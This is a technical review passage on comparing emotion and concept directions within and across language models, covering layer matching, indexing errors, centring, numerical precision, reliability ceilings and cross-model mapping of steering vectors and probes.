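### Agreement at five fixed depths

Gabriel and colleagues compared five small base models at equal fractions of depth. Four were transformers, and the fifth was Mamba, which replaces attention with a different mechanism. They took activations for 160 short texts at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of depth, averaged them over each text's tokens, and computed the cosine distances between texts. They then correlated each model's distances with those of the other models, and repeated the whole procedure with a second set of texts.

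The correlation was about 0.9 at the embeddings, which Gabriel and colleagues attribute to texts sharing the same words. It was lowest at 25% of depth, ranged from 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle of the network, and rose to about 0.65 at the last layer. Even the lowest value was far above chance, since random matching gave correlations around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04.

Agreement at 25% may be low because the models organise texts differently at that stage, or because they reach the same stage at different depths. Gabriel and colleagues compared models only at equal fractions, so they can't tell which explanation is right. Comparing every pair of layers, as Wolfram and Schein did, would show whether a layer at 25% in one model matches the layer at 35% in another much better than the layer at 25%.

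The middle layers may also be a poor place to compare whole activations. In the four transformers, two principal components accounted for 98% to 99.8% of the variance in these layers, so the distances between texts depended almost entirely on those two components. Jeong's emotion vectors, which have their common component removed, agreed much better between models at middle depths.

### How both kinds of evidence can be right

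Two layers can match well overall while only one represents a concept clearly. Whole-activation comparisons mostly depend on whatever varies most between texts, and valence may account for little of that variation. If two layers match perfectly on a component with 95% of the variance, their CKA is 0.997 even if the other 5% is valence in one layer and something unrelated in the other. A diagonal of high values in a table of layer similarities is therefore weak evidence that matching layers represent valence equally well.

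If models simply stretched the same process over different numbers of layers, the peaks for every concept should shift together between models. Apertus and Gemma-4-E4B provide only weak evidence against this. With Gemma's stories, arousal's correlation with the second component peaks at 81% of depth in Apertus and 86% in Gemma, while the valence peaks are 59 percentage points apart. The evidence is weak because Gemma's arousal correlation is nearly as high in layer 4 (0.41) as at its peak in layer 36 (0.43), so a slightly different set of stories could have moved the peak to the other end of the network.

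The evidence that layers roughly correspond across models is stronger than the evidence that valence appears at very different depths. The first covers many pairs of models and several methods, while the second rests mainly on one pair and one measure. If the difference in valence depth is real, it is too large to explain by modestly stretching one model's depth scale. Gemma's correlation has already collapsed at 40% of depth, while Apertus's hasn't begun its steep rise by 55%. None of the studies of whole activations included either model, so it is also unclear whether their layers correspond in general.

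### What would settle it

As a quick first check, anyone could use the code and stories that Van der Ben and colleagues released to extract Gemma-4-E4B's vectors again from the 50th token onward, then predict the valence ratings of held-out emotions from the first five components together. If the predictions stay accurate after layer 16, valence has only moved to another component. If their accuracy also drops sharply, the difference from Apertus is much more convincing.

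A general answer needs more models and concepts:

1. Choose several model families with at least two sizes each, and run the same texts through all of them. None of the models under test should have written the texts.
2. At every layer, compute a difference of means for each concept from half of the texts, and measure how well it separates the other half. This avoids relying on the order of principal components.
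3. Use a separate set of ordinary texts to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another. Find the path through this table that has the highest total similarity and never goes backwards. Unlike optimal transport with equal shares, this allows one model to go through a stage faster than another.
4. Take each concept's curve in one model and use it to predict the curve in another, matching layers by equal fractions, by counting back from the end, and by the path from step 3.
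5. Repeat with resampled texts, and with a second set of texts, to see how much each curve moves within a single model.

If equal fractions predict the curves as well as the measured path, researchers can keep using them. If the path predicts the curves better for most concepts, they should measure the correspondence for each pair of models. If no rule predicts the curve for valence but the rules work for other concepts, researchers should run a separate layer sweep for valence in every model. The fifth step gives the margin of error, because a gap between two models means little if new stories can shift the curve as far within one model.

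## Comparing two groups' directions in the same model

Two groups that study the same model can compare their directions with a plain cosine, because both vectors come from the same residual stream. But the cosine is informative only if both groups took their vectors from the same place and in the same way. If one group's "afraid" vector has a cosine of 0.4 with another's, the groups may have found different representations of fear, or one may have read a different layer, averaged over different tokens or subtracted a different mean.

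### What has to match

| What to match | A typical mismatch |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | One group uses the base model and the other the chat version |
| Layer and hook point | "Layer 12" means the 12th block's output in one program and the 13th's in another |
| Token position | One group reads the last token and the other averages over the text |
| Chat template | Only one group wraps its texts in the markers of a conversation |
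| Texts | The texts differ in topic, length or writer |
| Centring | One group subtracts the mean of all emotions and the other the mean of neutral texts |
| Removal of confounds | Only one group removes components found in neutral text |
| Numerical precision | One group stores the weights in 16 bits and the other in 8 |

It is easy to compare the wrong checkpoints. Jeong first extracted vectors from the base version of Mistral 7B v0.1, but his chat model was v0.3, so he had to repeat the extraction with the v0.3 base. His tables of distances between emotions correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 between the base and chat versions of the same model in five families, and at 0.19 in Gemma-3 1B. These correlations can't show whether the vectors themselves agree, because chat training could have rotated all of them together without changing the distances.

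The choice of token can also change which layer a group reads. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, extracted a sentiment direction from pairs of pleased and annoyed messages and chose the layer where two halves of the data agreed best. For English in Gemma 4 E2B, this was layer 25 when they read the last token and layer 12 when they averaged over all tokens.

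They also compared directions from different texts in the same language, model and layer. The texts were Hausa or Yoruba messages by native writers and several kinds of translation. The median cosine with the direction from the native writers' messages was 0.34 for human translations from English, 0.40 for machine translations, and 0.76 for the native messages translated into English and back, which kept most of their content.

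Two groups can also compute their directions from different kinds of data. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compares two difference-of-means vectors for the same cue at the same layer, one from contrastive data and one from synthetic data. Their cosine similarity is 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B.

### The commonest indexing error

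Many researchers record activations with TransformerLens, a library for studying a model's internals, or with Hugging Face's transformers library. TransformerLens counts layers from 0 and calls the residual stream after layer N `blocks.N.hook_resid_post`. Hugging Face returns a list called `hidden_states`, whose entry 0 holds the embeddings. The output of layer N is at `hidden_states[N+1]`, so someone who uses N in both libraries compares activations one layer apart.

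Jeong used both TransformerLens and Hugging Face because TransformerLens didn't support two of his model families. He checked that they gave the same result by extracting all 21 emotion vectors from the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B with each library. The average cosine between the vectors from block 11 in TransformerLens and those from `hidden_states[12]` in Hugging Face was 0.999998, and the lowest was 0.999997. Unlike most of his results, these are cosines between the vectors themselves. He tested only one layer of one model, and the last layer needs its own check because Hugging Face often applies the final normalisation to the last entry of `hidden_states`.

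An error of one layer matters more when the direction turns faster from layer to layer. If the direction turned by 45 degrees at every layer, the error would reduce the cosine similarity of a perfect match from 1 to about 0.7. The persona direction from Kocielnik and colleagues turns much more slowly, so the error would probably reduce the similarity only slightly.

The most reliable test is to run one sentence through both programs and compare the raw activations. They should match almost exactly at the right index and not at the next one. If they don't match at any index, TransformerLens may have rewritten the model's weights when loading them. Hollowell turned this feature off so that his activations would correspond to the released weights.

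### Centring and the removal of confounds

Centring can change a cosine a great deal. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares the average activations for three kinds of sycophancy at layer 18 of one model. The raw averages have pairwise cosines of 0.990 to 0.996. Subtracting the content they share lowers these to between 0.63 and 0.87.

Two groups that both centre their vectors can still subtract different things. Let $m_i$ be the average activation for emotion $i$, $\bar m$ the mean over all the emotions and $n$ the average for neutral texts. Then

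$$m_i - n = (m_i - \bar m) + (\bar m - n)$$

The left side is the vector one group gets by subtracting neutral texts, and the first term on the right is the vector another group gets by subtracting the mean over emotions. The last term is the same for every emotion. If it is perpendicular to the first term, the two groups' vectors have a cosine of 0.71 when the terms are equally long and 0.45 when the last term is twice as long, even with identical texts and activations.

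This mismatch is easy to repair when both groups publish vectors for the same emotions. Subtracting the average of each group's vectors from every vector in its set removes the last term exactly. If the emotions differ, the groups can do this with the ones they share. The repair fails if a group scaled its vectors to length 1 after subtracting the neutral average, as Jeong did in some of his tests.

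Hollowell removed confounds from his emotion vectors by projecting out components found in neutral dialogues, which took away 18% of the vectors' variance. Projection only removes part of a vector, so the cosine between the original and cleaned vectors is the square root of the share of variance that remains, here $\sqrt{0.82} \approx 0.91$ for a typical emotion. Hollowell released both versions, so a group that did not remove confounds can compare its vectors with his raw ones.

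### Jeong's tests of the pipeline

Jeong measured how much such choices can matter in the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. An earlier study of his had taken emotion vectors from stories that these models wrote themselves, with weights stored as 8-bit integers (INT8). He compared four sets of vectors:

- **Set A** comes from passages that the model only reads, in fp16, a 16-bit number format.
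- **Set B** comes from stories that the model writes in fp16, with different settings from the earlier study.
- **Set C** comes from stories that the model writes in fp16, with the earlier study's settings.
- **Set D** is the earlier study's own set, in INT8.

| Sets | Intended comparison | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Reading against writing | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| B and C | Eight settings for writing | 0.019 | 0.033 |
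| C and D | fp16 against INT8 | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| A and D | All of these together | 0.409 | 0.325 |

Every number is a rank correlation between two tables of pairwise cosines, not a cosine between two "afraid" vectors. A correlation near zero implies that the vectors differ, since nearly identical vectors would produce nearly identical tables, but it doesn't measure how much they differ.

Sets A and C differ in more than reading versus writing, although Jeong calls their comparison a clean test of that distinction. Set A comes from the last token at layer 13 in Mistral and 12 in Llama, with the mean over emotions subtracted. Set C comes from a token halfway through the text at layer 16, with a neutral average subtracted. Any of these differences could have lowered the correlation.

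The eight settings that separate B from C are:

| Setting | Set C | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per emotion | 5 | 1 |
| Texts per prompt | 10 | 1 |
| How the model picks the next token | Most probable | Random sampling |
| Maximum length | 256 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Token read | Halfway through the text | Last |
| Layer | Middle (16 of 32) | Best layer |
| Chat template | Yes | No |
| Subtracted average | Neutral stories | All emotions |

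Jeong changed all eight settings at once, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement comes from the layer. The layer's share is probably small. In Hollowell's sweep of Gemma 2 27B, the tables from even the two least similar neighbouring layers scored 0.94 on a related measure, so moving a few layers is unlikely to lower the correlation to 0.02 by itself. Measuring the layer's effect would take little compute, because a single run over C's stories gives activations at every layer.

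Noise is a more likely cause. Set B appears to use one story per emotion, so anything peculiar to that story becomes part of the emotion's vector. Set C nominally has 50 stories per emotion, but only about five should be distinct, because a model that always picks the most probable token should write the same story each time it gets the same prompt. Jeong doesn't report how well either set would correlate with a repeat of itself, and without that figure a correlation of 0.02 can't be attributed to the settings.

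The paper also describes set B inconsistently. One passage says that B used INT8 and was the same as D, but B and D have different correlations with C. A figure caption says that B used fp16, which fits those correlations.

The exact correlations deserve little weight because they come from a single-author preprint that tested two models. Still, the tests are a good reason to ask for all eight settings before comparing two studies that are both described as using generated text.

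### Numerical precision

Hollowell found that changing the numerical precision had almost no effect. He ran 40 stories for each of 171 emotions through Gemma 2 27B in bf16 (a 16-bit format) and in 32-bit precision, and compared each emotion's two vectors at layer 31. The average cosine was at least 0.99998 and the lowest was 0.9998. Changing the hardware made a similarly small difference. In contrast, Jeong's correlations of 0.215 and 0.527 between fp16 (another 16-bit format) and INT8 seem to show that precision matters a great deal.

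The two results are compatible. INT8 is coarser than bf16, and Jeong's models also wrote the stories used to extract the vectors. A small rounding difference can change one word and then every word after it, so his two sets of vectors probably come from different stories. Hollowell used the same stories at both precisions, which isolates the numerical effect.

Jeong's own numbers are another reason for doubt. In Mistral, set D correlates better with A (0.409) than with C (0.215), although D and C are meant to differ only in precision. Set C correlates poorly with all three other sets in that model, so it may have been unreliable.

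On fixed texts, groups can therefore ignore the difference between bf16 and 32-bit precision. For INT8, they should run the same stored texts at both precisions and compare the vectors. A separate problem with fp16 is that its largest value is about 65,500. Hollowell's activations at layer 31 became undefined in fp16, probably because some values exceeded that limit.

### How low a cosine can be and still mean something

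Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In Gemma 2 27B, which has 4,608 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.015. A cosine of 0.1 is almost seven standard deviations above chance, but a model's concept directions are far from random, so they exceed chance very easily.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports 385 trait directions at layer 20 of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, with a mean pairwise cosine of 0.003. The mean is near zero because large positive and negative cosines cancel. The first principal component accounts for 36.6% of the variance, which implies a root-mean-square cosine of at least about 0.36 if the directions are similar in length. Random directions in this model would have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.017.

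A better baseline for the cosine between two groups' directions for a concept is that concept's cosine with other concepts, especially the nearest ones. *From Stories to Features* (2026) extracted 1,036 concept directions from Qwen3-8B. At layer 22, the direction for warmth versus coldness has a median cosine of 0.163 with the other 1,035 directions, and a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy versus indifference. If two groups' warmth directions had a cosine of 0.85, they would be much more similar than warmth and a typical other concept, but less similar than warmth and empathy are within one group.

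In Hollowell's vectors at layer 31, "afraid" has a cosine of 0.987 with "scared" and 0.933 with "terrified". Another group's "afraid" vector is unlikely to be closer to his than his own "scared" vector is, so the similarity between near-synonyms within one group's set is often too strict a baseline for comparing two groups' vectors.

### How high a cosine can be expected to go

Sampling noise puts a ceiling on the cosine. The reliability $r$ of a direction is the cosine to expect between two extractions from independent texts of the same kind and number. If the noise is independent of the direction, the cosine between an estimate and the true direction is $\sqrt{r}$. For two groups with reliabilities $r_A$ and $r_B$, the expected cosine is therefore

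$$\cos(\hat d_A, \hat d_B) \approx \cos(d_A, d_B)\,\sqrt{r_A r_B}$$

where the hats mark the estimates. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the cosine can be expected to reach only $\sqrt{0.48} \approx 0.69$, even if the true directions are identical. An observed cosine of 0.65 would then be close to perfect agreement.

Researchers usually estimate reliability by splitting their texts in two and comparing the halves. This gives the reliability of half the data, which is lower than that of the full set. Said and colleagues convert it to the full-set reliability with the Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$. If 0.6 and 0.8 are half-sample cosines, the full-set reliabilities are 0.75 and 0.89, and the ceiling rises from 0.69 to 0.82. Researchers therefore have to state whether the reliabilities they report are for half the data or the full set.

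In their comparison of Hausa texts in Gemma 4 E4B, the native direction at the last token had a cosine of 0.58 with the machine-translated one, against a ceiling of 0.82. The 95% interval for the gap ran from 0.04 to 0.45, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. For human translations, the cosine was lower, at 0.43 with a ceiling of 0.74, but the interval for the gap included zero.

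The cosine can exceed the ceiling, and it did in all fifteen comparisons between native messages and the same messages translated into English and back. The formula for the ceiling assumes that the errors are independent, but the two sets share most of their content, so they probably also share chance features.

For the same reason, the halves shouldn't share topics or speakers. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) extracted emotion directions from a speech model using recordings of ten people. About a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions came from the shared voices. When the directions came from separate groups of speakers, "angry" had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with "surprise". Although 0.65 looks mediocre, it was the best available match, and it was so close to 0.60 that the cosine barely distinguished the two emotions.

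This check is needed even when a probe scores well. Said and colleagues found that the sentiment direction for Yoruba in Gemma 4 E2B had a half-sample cosine of only 0.10, although a probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of new messages correctly. Probe weights were less repeatable than differences of means in all 23 cases they could test. For the last token in Gemma 4 E4B in English, the half-sample cosine was 0.68 for probe weights and 0.88 for the difference of means.

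A direction can also be highly reliable because it picks up the wrong feature. In one Yoruba case, the two halves agreed at 0.94, but the direction had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separated long messages from short ones.

Two vectors can have similar effects even when their cosine is well below the ceiling. Braun found that steering vectors from seven types of prompt pointed in different directions but steered Llama 2 7B about equally well. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, vectors trained by optimisation were almost perpendicular to the difference-of-means vectors but had comparable effects on behaviour.

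### A worked example

Suppose a group wants to compare its own "afraid" direction in Gemma 2 27B with Hollowell's. The group has 40 stories for each of his 171 emotions, on 40 topics that he didn't use.

1. Take the published vector for "afraid" at layer 31. Hollowell's file holds an array of 171 emotions by 46 layers by 4,608 numbers, with layers counted from 0.
2. Load the base model in bf16, without a chat template. In Hugging Face, the matching activations are in `hidden_states[32]`.
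3. Average each story's activations from the 50th token onward, average over the stories for each emotion, and subtract the mean over all 171 emotions.
4. Apply the same clean-up. Subtracting Hollowell's cleaned vectors from his raw ones leaves only what he removed. If he removed no more than 170 components, the group can recover them from these differences and project them out of its own vectors.
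5. Compute the cosine with the published "afraid" vector at layers 29 to 33, and with the other published emotions at layer 31.
6. Divide the 40 topics into two halves, repeat the extraction on each and take the cosine between the results.

The numbers below are invented and based on the assumption that the published vector has a cosine of 0.95 with the corresponding vector one layer away. The last column shows the result if the group had used `hidden_states[31]` by mistake.

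| Published "afraid" vector | New vector, correct index | New vector, wrong index |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 29 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Layer 30 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Layer 31 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Layer 32 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Layer 33 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

With the wrong index, the cosine at layer 31 is still 0.86, which is high enough that the group might not notice the error. Checking the neighbouring layers reveals it, because the best match is at layer 30. If the published vector's direction hardly changed between these layers, the cosines would be too similar to reveal the mistake, but the mistake would also do little harm.

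Checking neighbouring layers also shows whether a result depends on the layer chosen. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports the cosine between a persona vector and a refusal direction at every layer of two models. The cosine is negative at nearly all of these layers and reaches about −0.23 at layers 16 and 17 of the Llama model, so the negative relationship isn't specific to the layer used for extraction.

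If the group's two halves have a cosine of 0.75, the reliability of its full set is $2 \times 0.75 / 1.75 = 0.86$. Hollowell's vector was computed from 1,200 stories, so with the same noise per story its reliability would be above 0.99. The ceiling on the cosine between the two vectors would then be about 0.92, and the observed 0.90 is close to it.

The new vector would also have a cosine of about 0.89 with the published "scared". The 0.01 between "afraid" and "scared" is too small to show that the groups found the same direction for "afraid" in particular, rather than for fear in general. The group could report the result like this:

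In the base version of Gemma 2 27B (bf16, no chat template), our "afraid" direction has a cosine of 0.90 with Hollowell's cleaned "afraid" vector after block 31 of 46, counting from 0. The cosine is 0.86 at blocks 30 and 32. Our direction also has a cosine of 0.89 with his "scared" vector at block 31. Directions computed from two halves of our data, with no topic shared between them, have a cosine of 0.75, so the highest cosine we could expect with his vector is about 0.92. Our direction and his agree about as well as the noise allows, but the comparison does not distinguish "afraid" from "scared".

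## Comparing directions from different models

When two directions come from different models, the layer, tokens and texts still have to match, but a plain cosine no longer works because the models' residual streams have different coordinates. Researchers can instead use RSA to compare how each model arranges a set of concepts, but the result describes only the set as a whole. To make a claim about "afraid" alone, they can learn a map from one model's residual stream to the other's and use it to carry the direction across, provided that the map works for emotional text.

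### How far models agree on the arrangement of emotions

Jeong computed the distances between 21 emotions in each of his twelve models, reading each model at its own best layer, and then correlated these distances for every pair of models. Among the chat versions of the five families other than Gemma, the ten rank correlations range from 0.74 (Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B) to 0.92 (the two Llama models), with a mean of 0.83. The base versions gave a similar range.

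These high correlations don't show that every emotion has the same place in both models. Only 20 of the 210 pairs involve "afraid", so if those 20 distances were unrelated and the other 190 matched perfectly, the correlation would still be about 190/210, or 0.90. With two misplaced emotions, 39 pairs would be unrelated and the correlation would be about 0.81, which is what Jeong found for Qwen and Llama 3.2. The disagreement is probably spread over many emotions, but the correlation alone can't show this. A researcher can correlate the 20 distances from "afraid" separately, though even a perfect match would only show that "afraid" has the same neighbours in both models.

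Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, make the same criticism of similarity scores and compare models one concept at a time. They train a regression on one image model's activations to predict how strongly each image shows a concept from a second model. They then compare its accuracy with that of a regression on the second model's own activations, since even that one makes errors. The method should also work for text. A researcher could train a regression on Qwen's activations to predict each story's score along Llama's "afraid" direction, then test it on new stories. Accurate predictions would show that Qwen's activations contain the information, but not that Qwen has a similar direction.

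Shared words may also explain part of Jeong's correlations, because all his models read the same passages, and in Gemma 2 27B the token embeddings alone produced much of the arrangement seen in later layers. Jeong reports no embedding baseline, and he compares each correlation with the others in his study rather than with a chance level.

### Gemma-3 1B and the limits of rescaling

The base version of Gemma-3 1B has a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.25 with each of the other eleven models, including its own chat version. Jeong attributes this to its anisotropy of 0.997. He argues that when all activations point nearly the same way, noise dominates the differences between emotions, so the low correlations are not evidence that Gemma arranges emotions differently. He recommends reporting the anisotropy with every correlation and distrusting results from models with an anisotropy above about 0.95.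 The chat version's anisotropy is also above that threshold, at 0.982, and its correlations with the five other families' chat models are between 0.53 and 0.63.

Anisotropy is a useful warning sign, but it can't fully explain the problem, because subtracting the mean over all emotions removes whatever the emotions share. The cosines in the base model's table also vary too much for simple noise. Their standard deviation is 0.333, while independent noise in Gemma's 1,152 dimensions would give about 0.03. In the five other families, the standard deviation is less than 0.13. A few very large components, whether real or numerical artifacts, probably dominate the vectors. Jeong suggests re-extracting the vectors in bf16 or 32-bit precision, which would show how much of the problem comes from fp16.

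He first tried to correct for the anisotropy by rescaling each model's table:

$$\text{RDM}' = \frac{\text{RDM} - (1 - \text{anisotropy})}{\text{std}(\text{RDM})}$$

This correction made no difference because subtracting one constant from every distance in a table and dividing by another, positive constant cannot change a Pearson or Spearman correlation. A Pearson correlation already subtracts each table's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which undoes any such change. A Spearman correlation uses only the order of the distances, which stays the same. For example, subtracting 0.1 from the distances 0.2, 1.0 and 1.6 and then dividing by 0.5 gives 0.2, 1.8 and 3.0. The order is the same, and the two gaps are still in the ratio 4 to 3.

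A correction has to change the vectors before the cosines are computed, for example by removing the directions along which the activations vary most. Jeong also lists non-linear changes to the distances as a possible correction. But a change that preserves the order of the distances would not affect the Spearman correlation that he reports, though it could affect the Pearson correlation.

### Carrying a direction across

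To build a map between models A and B, a researcher runs both on the same ordinary texts, records a layer of each, and fits a matrix and an offset that predict B's activations from A's:

$$h_B \approx M_{A \to B}\, h_A + b_{A \to B}$$

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* does this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. The study fixed the relative depth in advance at about 0.44, which gave layer 14 of 32 in Llama and Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. It fitted each map on 12,800 Wikipedia texts using ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. The texts had no concept labels, so the maps could not learn where truthfulness or sentiment lies in the other model.

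Steering vectors and probes need different maps. A steering vector $\delta$ is a change in the activations. The offset cancels when we subtract one mapped activation from another, so the carried vector is $M_{A \to B}\,\delta$. A probe $w$ turns an activation into a score. To use it in B, we first translate B's activation back into A's space:

$$w \cdot h_A \approx w \cdot (M_{B \to A}\, h_B + b_{B \to A}) = (M_{B \to A}^{\top} w) \cdot h_B + \text{constant}$$

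The carried probe is therefore $M_{B \to A}^{\top} w$, which uses the reverse map.

Suppose both models have two dimensions and are identical except that B's first coordinate is twice as large as A's. The vector $(1, 1)$ in A then becomes $(2, 1)$ in B as a steering vector and $(0.5, 1)$ as a probe, and the cosine between them is 0.8. If the map from A to B is a rotation, the steering vector and the probe stay the same as each other.

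### How much survives the transfer

The researcher then tests the carried direction against B's own, on texts that played no part in fitting the map or finding either direction. The same study measures retention as the share of B's own performance that the carried direction keeps. For probes, it subtracts the chance level first:

$$\rho_{\text{probe}} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{carried}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - 0.5}$$

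If B's own probe scores 0.97 and the carried probe scores 0.90, the retention is 0.40/0.47, or 85%. For steering, the study scales the carried difference of means and B's own so that both change the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, then divides the effect of the carried one by the effect of B's own.

Six ordered pairs of models and two concepts (truthfulness and sentiment) gave twelve transfers. Probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, and steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect. In eleven of the twelve transfers, the steering vector kept a smaller percentage than the probe.

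The evidence is too weak to conclude that models agree more on how to read a concept than on how to change it. AUROC cannot exceed 1, which pushes the retention of good probes towards 100%. On a scale without that ceiling, probes kept 65% to 79% of their performance, and steering did worse than probes in only nine of the twelve cases. Nine cases are inconclusive by the thresholds the study set in advance.

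The maps may also have caused some of the loss. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in B's activations on new neutral texts, but only 13% to 47% on the concept texts. Ridge regression shrinks whatever it can't predict well, so features that hardly vary in encyclopedia articles may largely disappear in the transfer. One remedy is to fit the map on text more like the text it will be used on. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fits its maps for chat models on a mixture that is one-third chat data.

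Another option is to allow only rotations, which can't shrink vectors. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation that best lines up two sets of activations. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) tested it against linear regression and other maps for translating steering vectors from one model to another. Procrustes did best, and its translated vectors kept much of the effectiveness of vectors computed in the target model itself. Its advantage may partly reflect how much text the maps had to learn from, so the result doesn't show that rotations are always better.

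An average over concepts can hide some that completely fail to transfer. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) takes vectors that change the language of a model's replies and transfers them from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B (77% of its depth) to layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B (79%). The results cluster at two extremes, with some languages transferring almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

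Oozeer and colleagues (2025) also transfer interventions between models, including models from different families. Sudakov and colleagues describe the method as mapping a single layer of one model to a single layer of the other. One way to test such a map is to replace the target layer's real activation with the predicted one and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. A small change shows that the map preserves most of what later layers use on those texts, but not that any particular direction survives, because a map can largely preserve the next-token probabilities and still lose a concept that seldom affects them.

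### Transfer without a map

If one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, their coordinates may still correspond, and a researcher can try moving a vector across unchanged. Sinii and colleagues did this with vectors they had trained to improve mathematical reasoning, one per layer, putting each into the same layer of a related model. They scored the transfer on a scale where 1 means the transferred vectors helped as much as the receiving model's own and 0 means no improvement.

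| Model | Base model's vectors in the chat model | Chat model's vectors in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

Transfers to and from Qwen's mathematics models were mostly weaker. Among the 7B models, the mathematics model's vectors scored 0.74 in the base model but −0.34 in the chat model, where they reduced accuracy.

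Sinii and colleagues conclude that further training largely preserves the directions. That seems to overstate the result, as ten of the fourteen transfers scored below 0.4. The scores are also hard to compare between rows and columns, because each is relative to what the recipient gains from its own vectors. A model that gains little from its own vectors could get a high score from a small improvement. The experiment does show that a vector doesn't always keep its effect when moved between models with the same width, depth and ancestry.

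### Choosing which layers to pair

Both RSA and a learned map require a decision about which layer of one model to compare with which layer of the other.

| Pairing rule | Question it answers | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Equal depth fraction | Do the models agree at the same relative depth? | Agreement looks too low if one model reaches the same stage earlier |
| Peak to peak | Do they agree where each shows the concept most clearly? | The result depends on the measure and texts that define the peak |
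| Best match over all layer pairs | Do they agree at any pair of layers? | Agreement looks too high because of the search |
| Learned layer map | How well can one model's layers together predict the other's? | A good prediction may need several layers, with no single match |

Even equal fractions need an exact formula. To find the source layer for target layer $\ell_t$, one version that Sudakov and colleagues tested multiplies by the ratio of the models' depths and rounds down:

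$$\ell_s = \left\lfloor \frac{L_s}{L_t}\, \ell_t \right\rfloor$$

For a 32-layer model and a 42-layer model, this rule matches layer 28 of the deeper model to layer 21 of the shallower one. But if we start from layer 21 of the shallower model, it gives layer 27 of the deeper one. The study therefore has to state which model it started from as well as the rule.

Jeong's results use peak-to-peak pairing. He chose each layer without looking at any other model, so this choice did not directly inflate the correlations between models. It can still inflate them indirectly when the peak is the layer that best matches human ratings, because choosing both layers to agree with the same ratings also tends to make them agree with each other.

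Reporting the best match over all pairs of layers creates the most serious selection bias. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) re-examines the claim that neural networks come to represent the world more similarly as they grow. Many studies behind this claim compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score, which rises with the number of pairs even if the networks are unrelated. The paper's upper bound on this inflation grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ pairs. Going from two 12-layer models (144 pairs) to two 80-layer models (6,400 pairs) raises the bound by only about a third, so a few extra layers add little to the bias, most of which comes from searching at all.

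They correct for it by repeating the whole search on shuffled data, as in the permutation test for a peak layer. Here each shuffle changes how texts are matched between the two models, and the search covers every pair of layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure.

The shuffles also correct for CKA's chance level, which Gröger and colleagues show rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of examples. For 171 vectors of independent noise in each of two 4,096-dimensional models, CKA is about 0.96. Real emotion vectors vary along far fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it may still be well above zero. RSA doesn't have this problem at a single pair of layers, because shuffling the concepts gives an average Pearson or Spearman correlation of exactly zero.

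After this correction, most of the reported convergence between image and text models disappeared for global measures such as CKA, but agreement on which examples were nearest neighbours remained. Two models may therefore both place "scared" as the closest emotion to "afraid" but differ in the distances between less similar emotions.

As with a peak layer, the best pair's own score still has to come from texts that played no part in choosing it.

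Whichever rule a study uses to choose a layer, it has to apply that rule to both models. Van der Ben and colleagues didn't do this when they compared peak layers in open models with a preset layer in Claude.

### Recording where each choice came from

The replication by Hollowell includes a table that records whether each setting came from the Claude study or from him. It is a good model for comparisons between groups. The main entries are:

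| Setting | Value for Gemma 2 27B | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 171 words | Inherited |
| Tokens | Average from the 50th onward | Inherited |
| Vector | Emotion's mean minus the mean of all emotions | Inherited |
| Human ratings | Russell and Mehrabian, 45 emotions | Inherited |
| Removal of confounds | Components with half the variance of neutral dialogues | Threshold inherited, dialogues reconstructed, applied separately at each layer by his own choice |
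| Layer | 31 of 46 | "About two-thirds" inherited, exact layer his own choice |
| Checking the stories | 10 stories for each of 30 emotions | Sample inherited, coding rules his own |
| Sign of each component | Set by fixed lists of emotions | His own choice |
| Fitting the components | On all 171 emotions, then compared on the 45 with ratings | His own choice |

The last row shows why such a table is useful. The Claude study doesn't specify how it fitted the components for this comparison. In Gemma, arousal appears as the second component when Hollowell fits the components on all 171 emotions, but not when he fits them on the 45 rated ones. He reports that he used the smaller set earlier and later replaced it, so readers who suspect that he chose the larger set to suit the results at least know which choice to examine.

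But a table can't include information that the original study left out. Anthropic hasn't disclosed Claude's layer count, so nobody outside the company can check that the layer is two-thirds of the way up, or how the researchers rounded.

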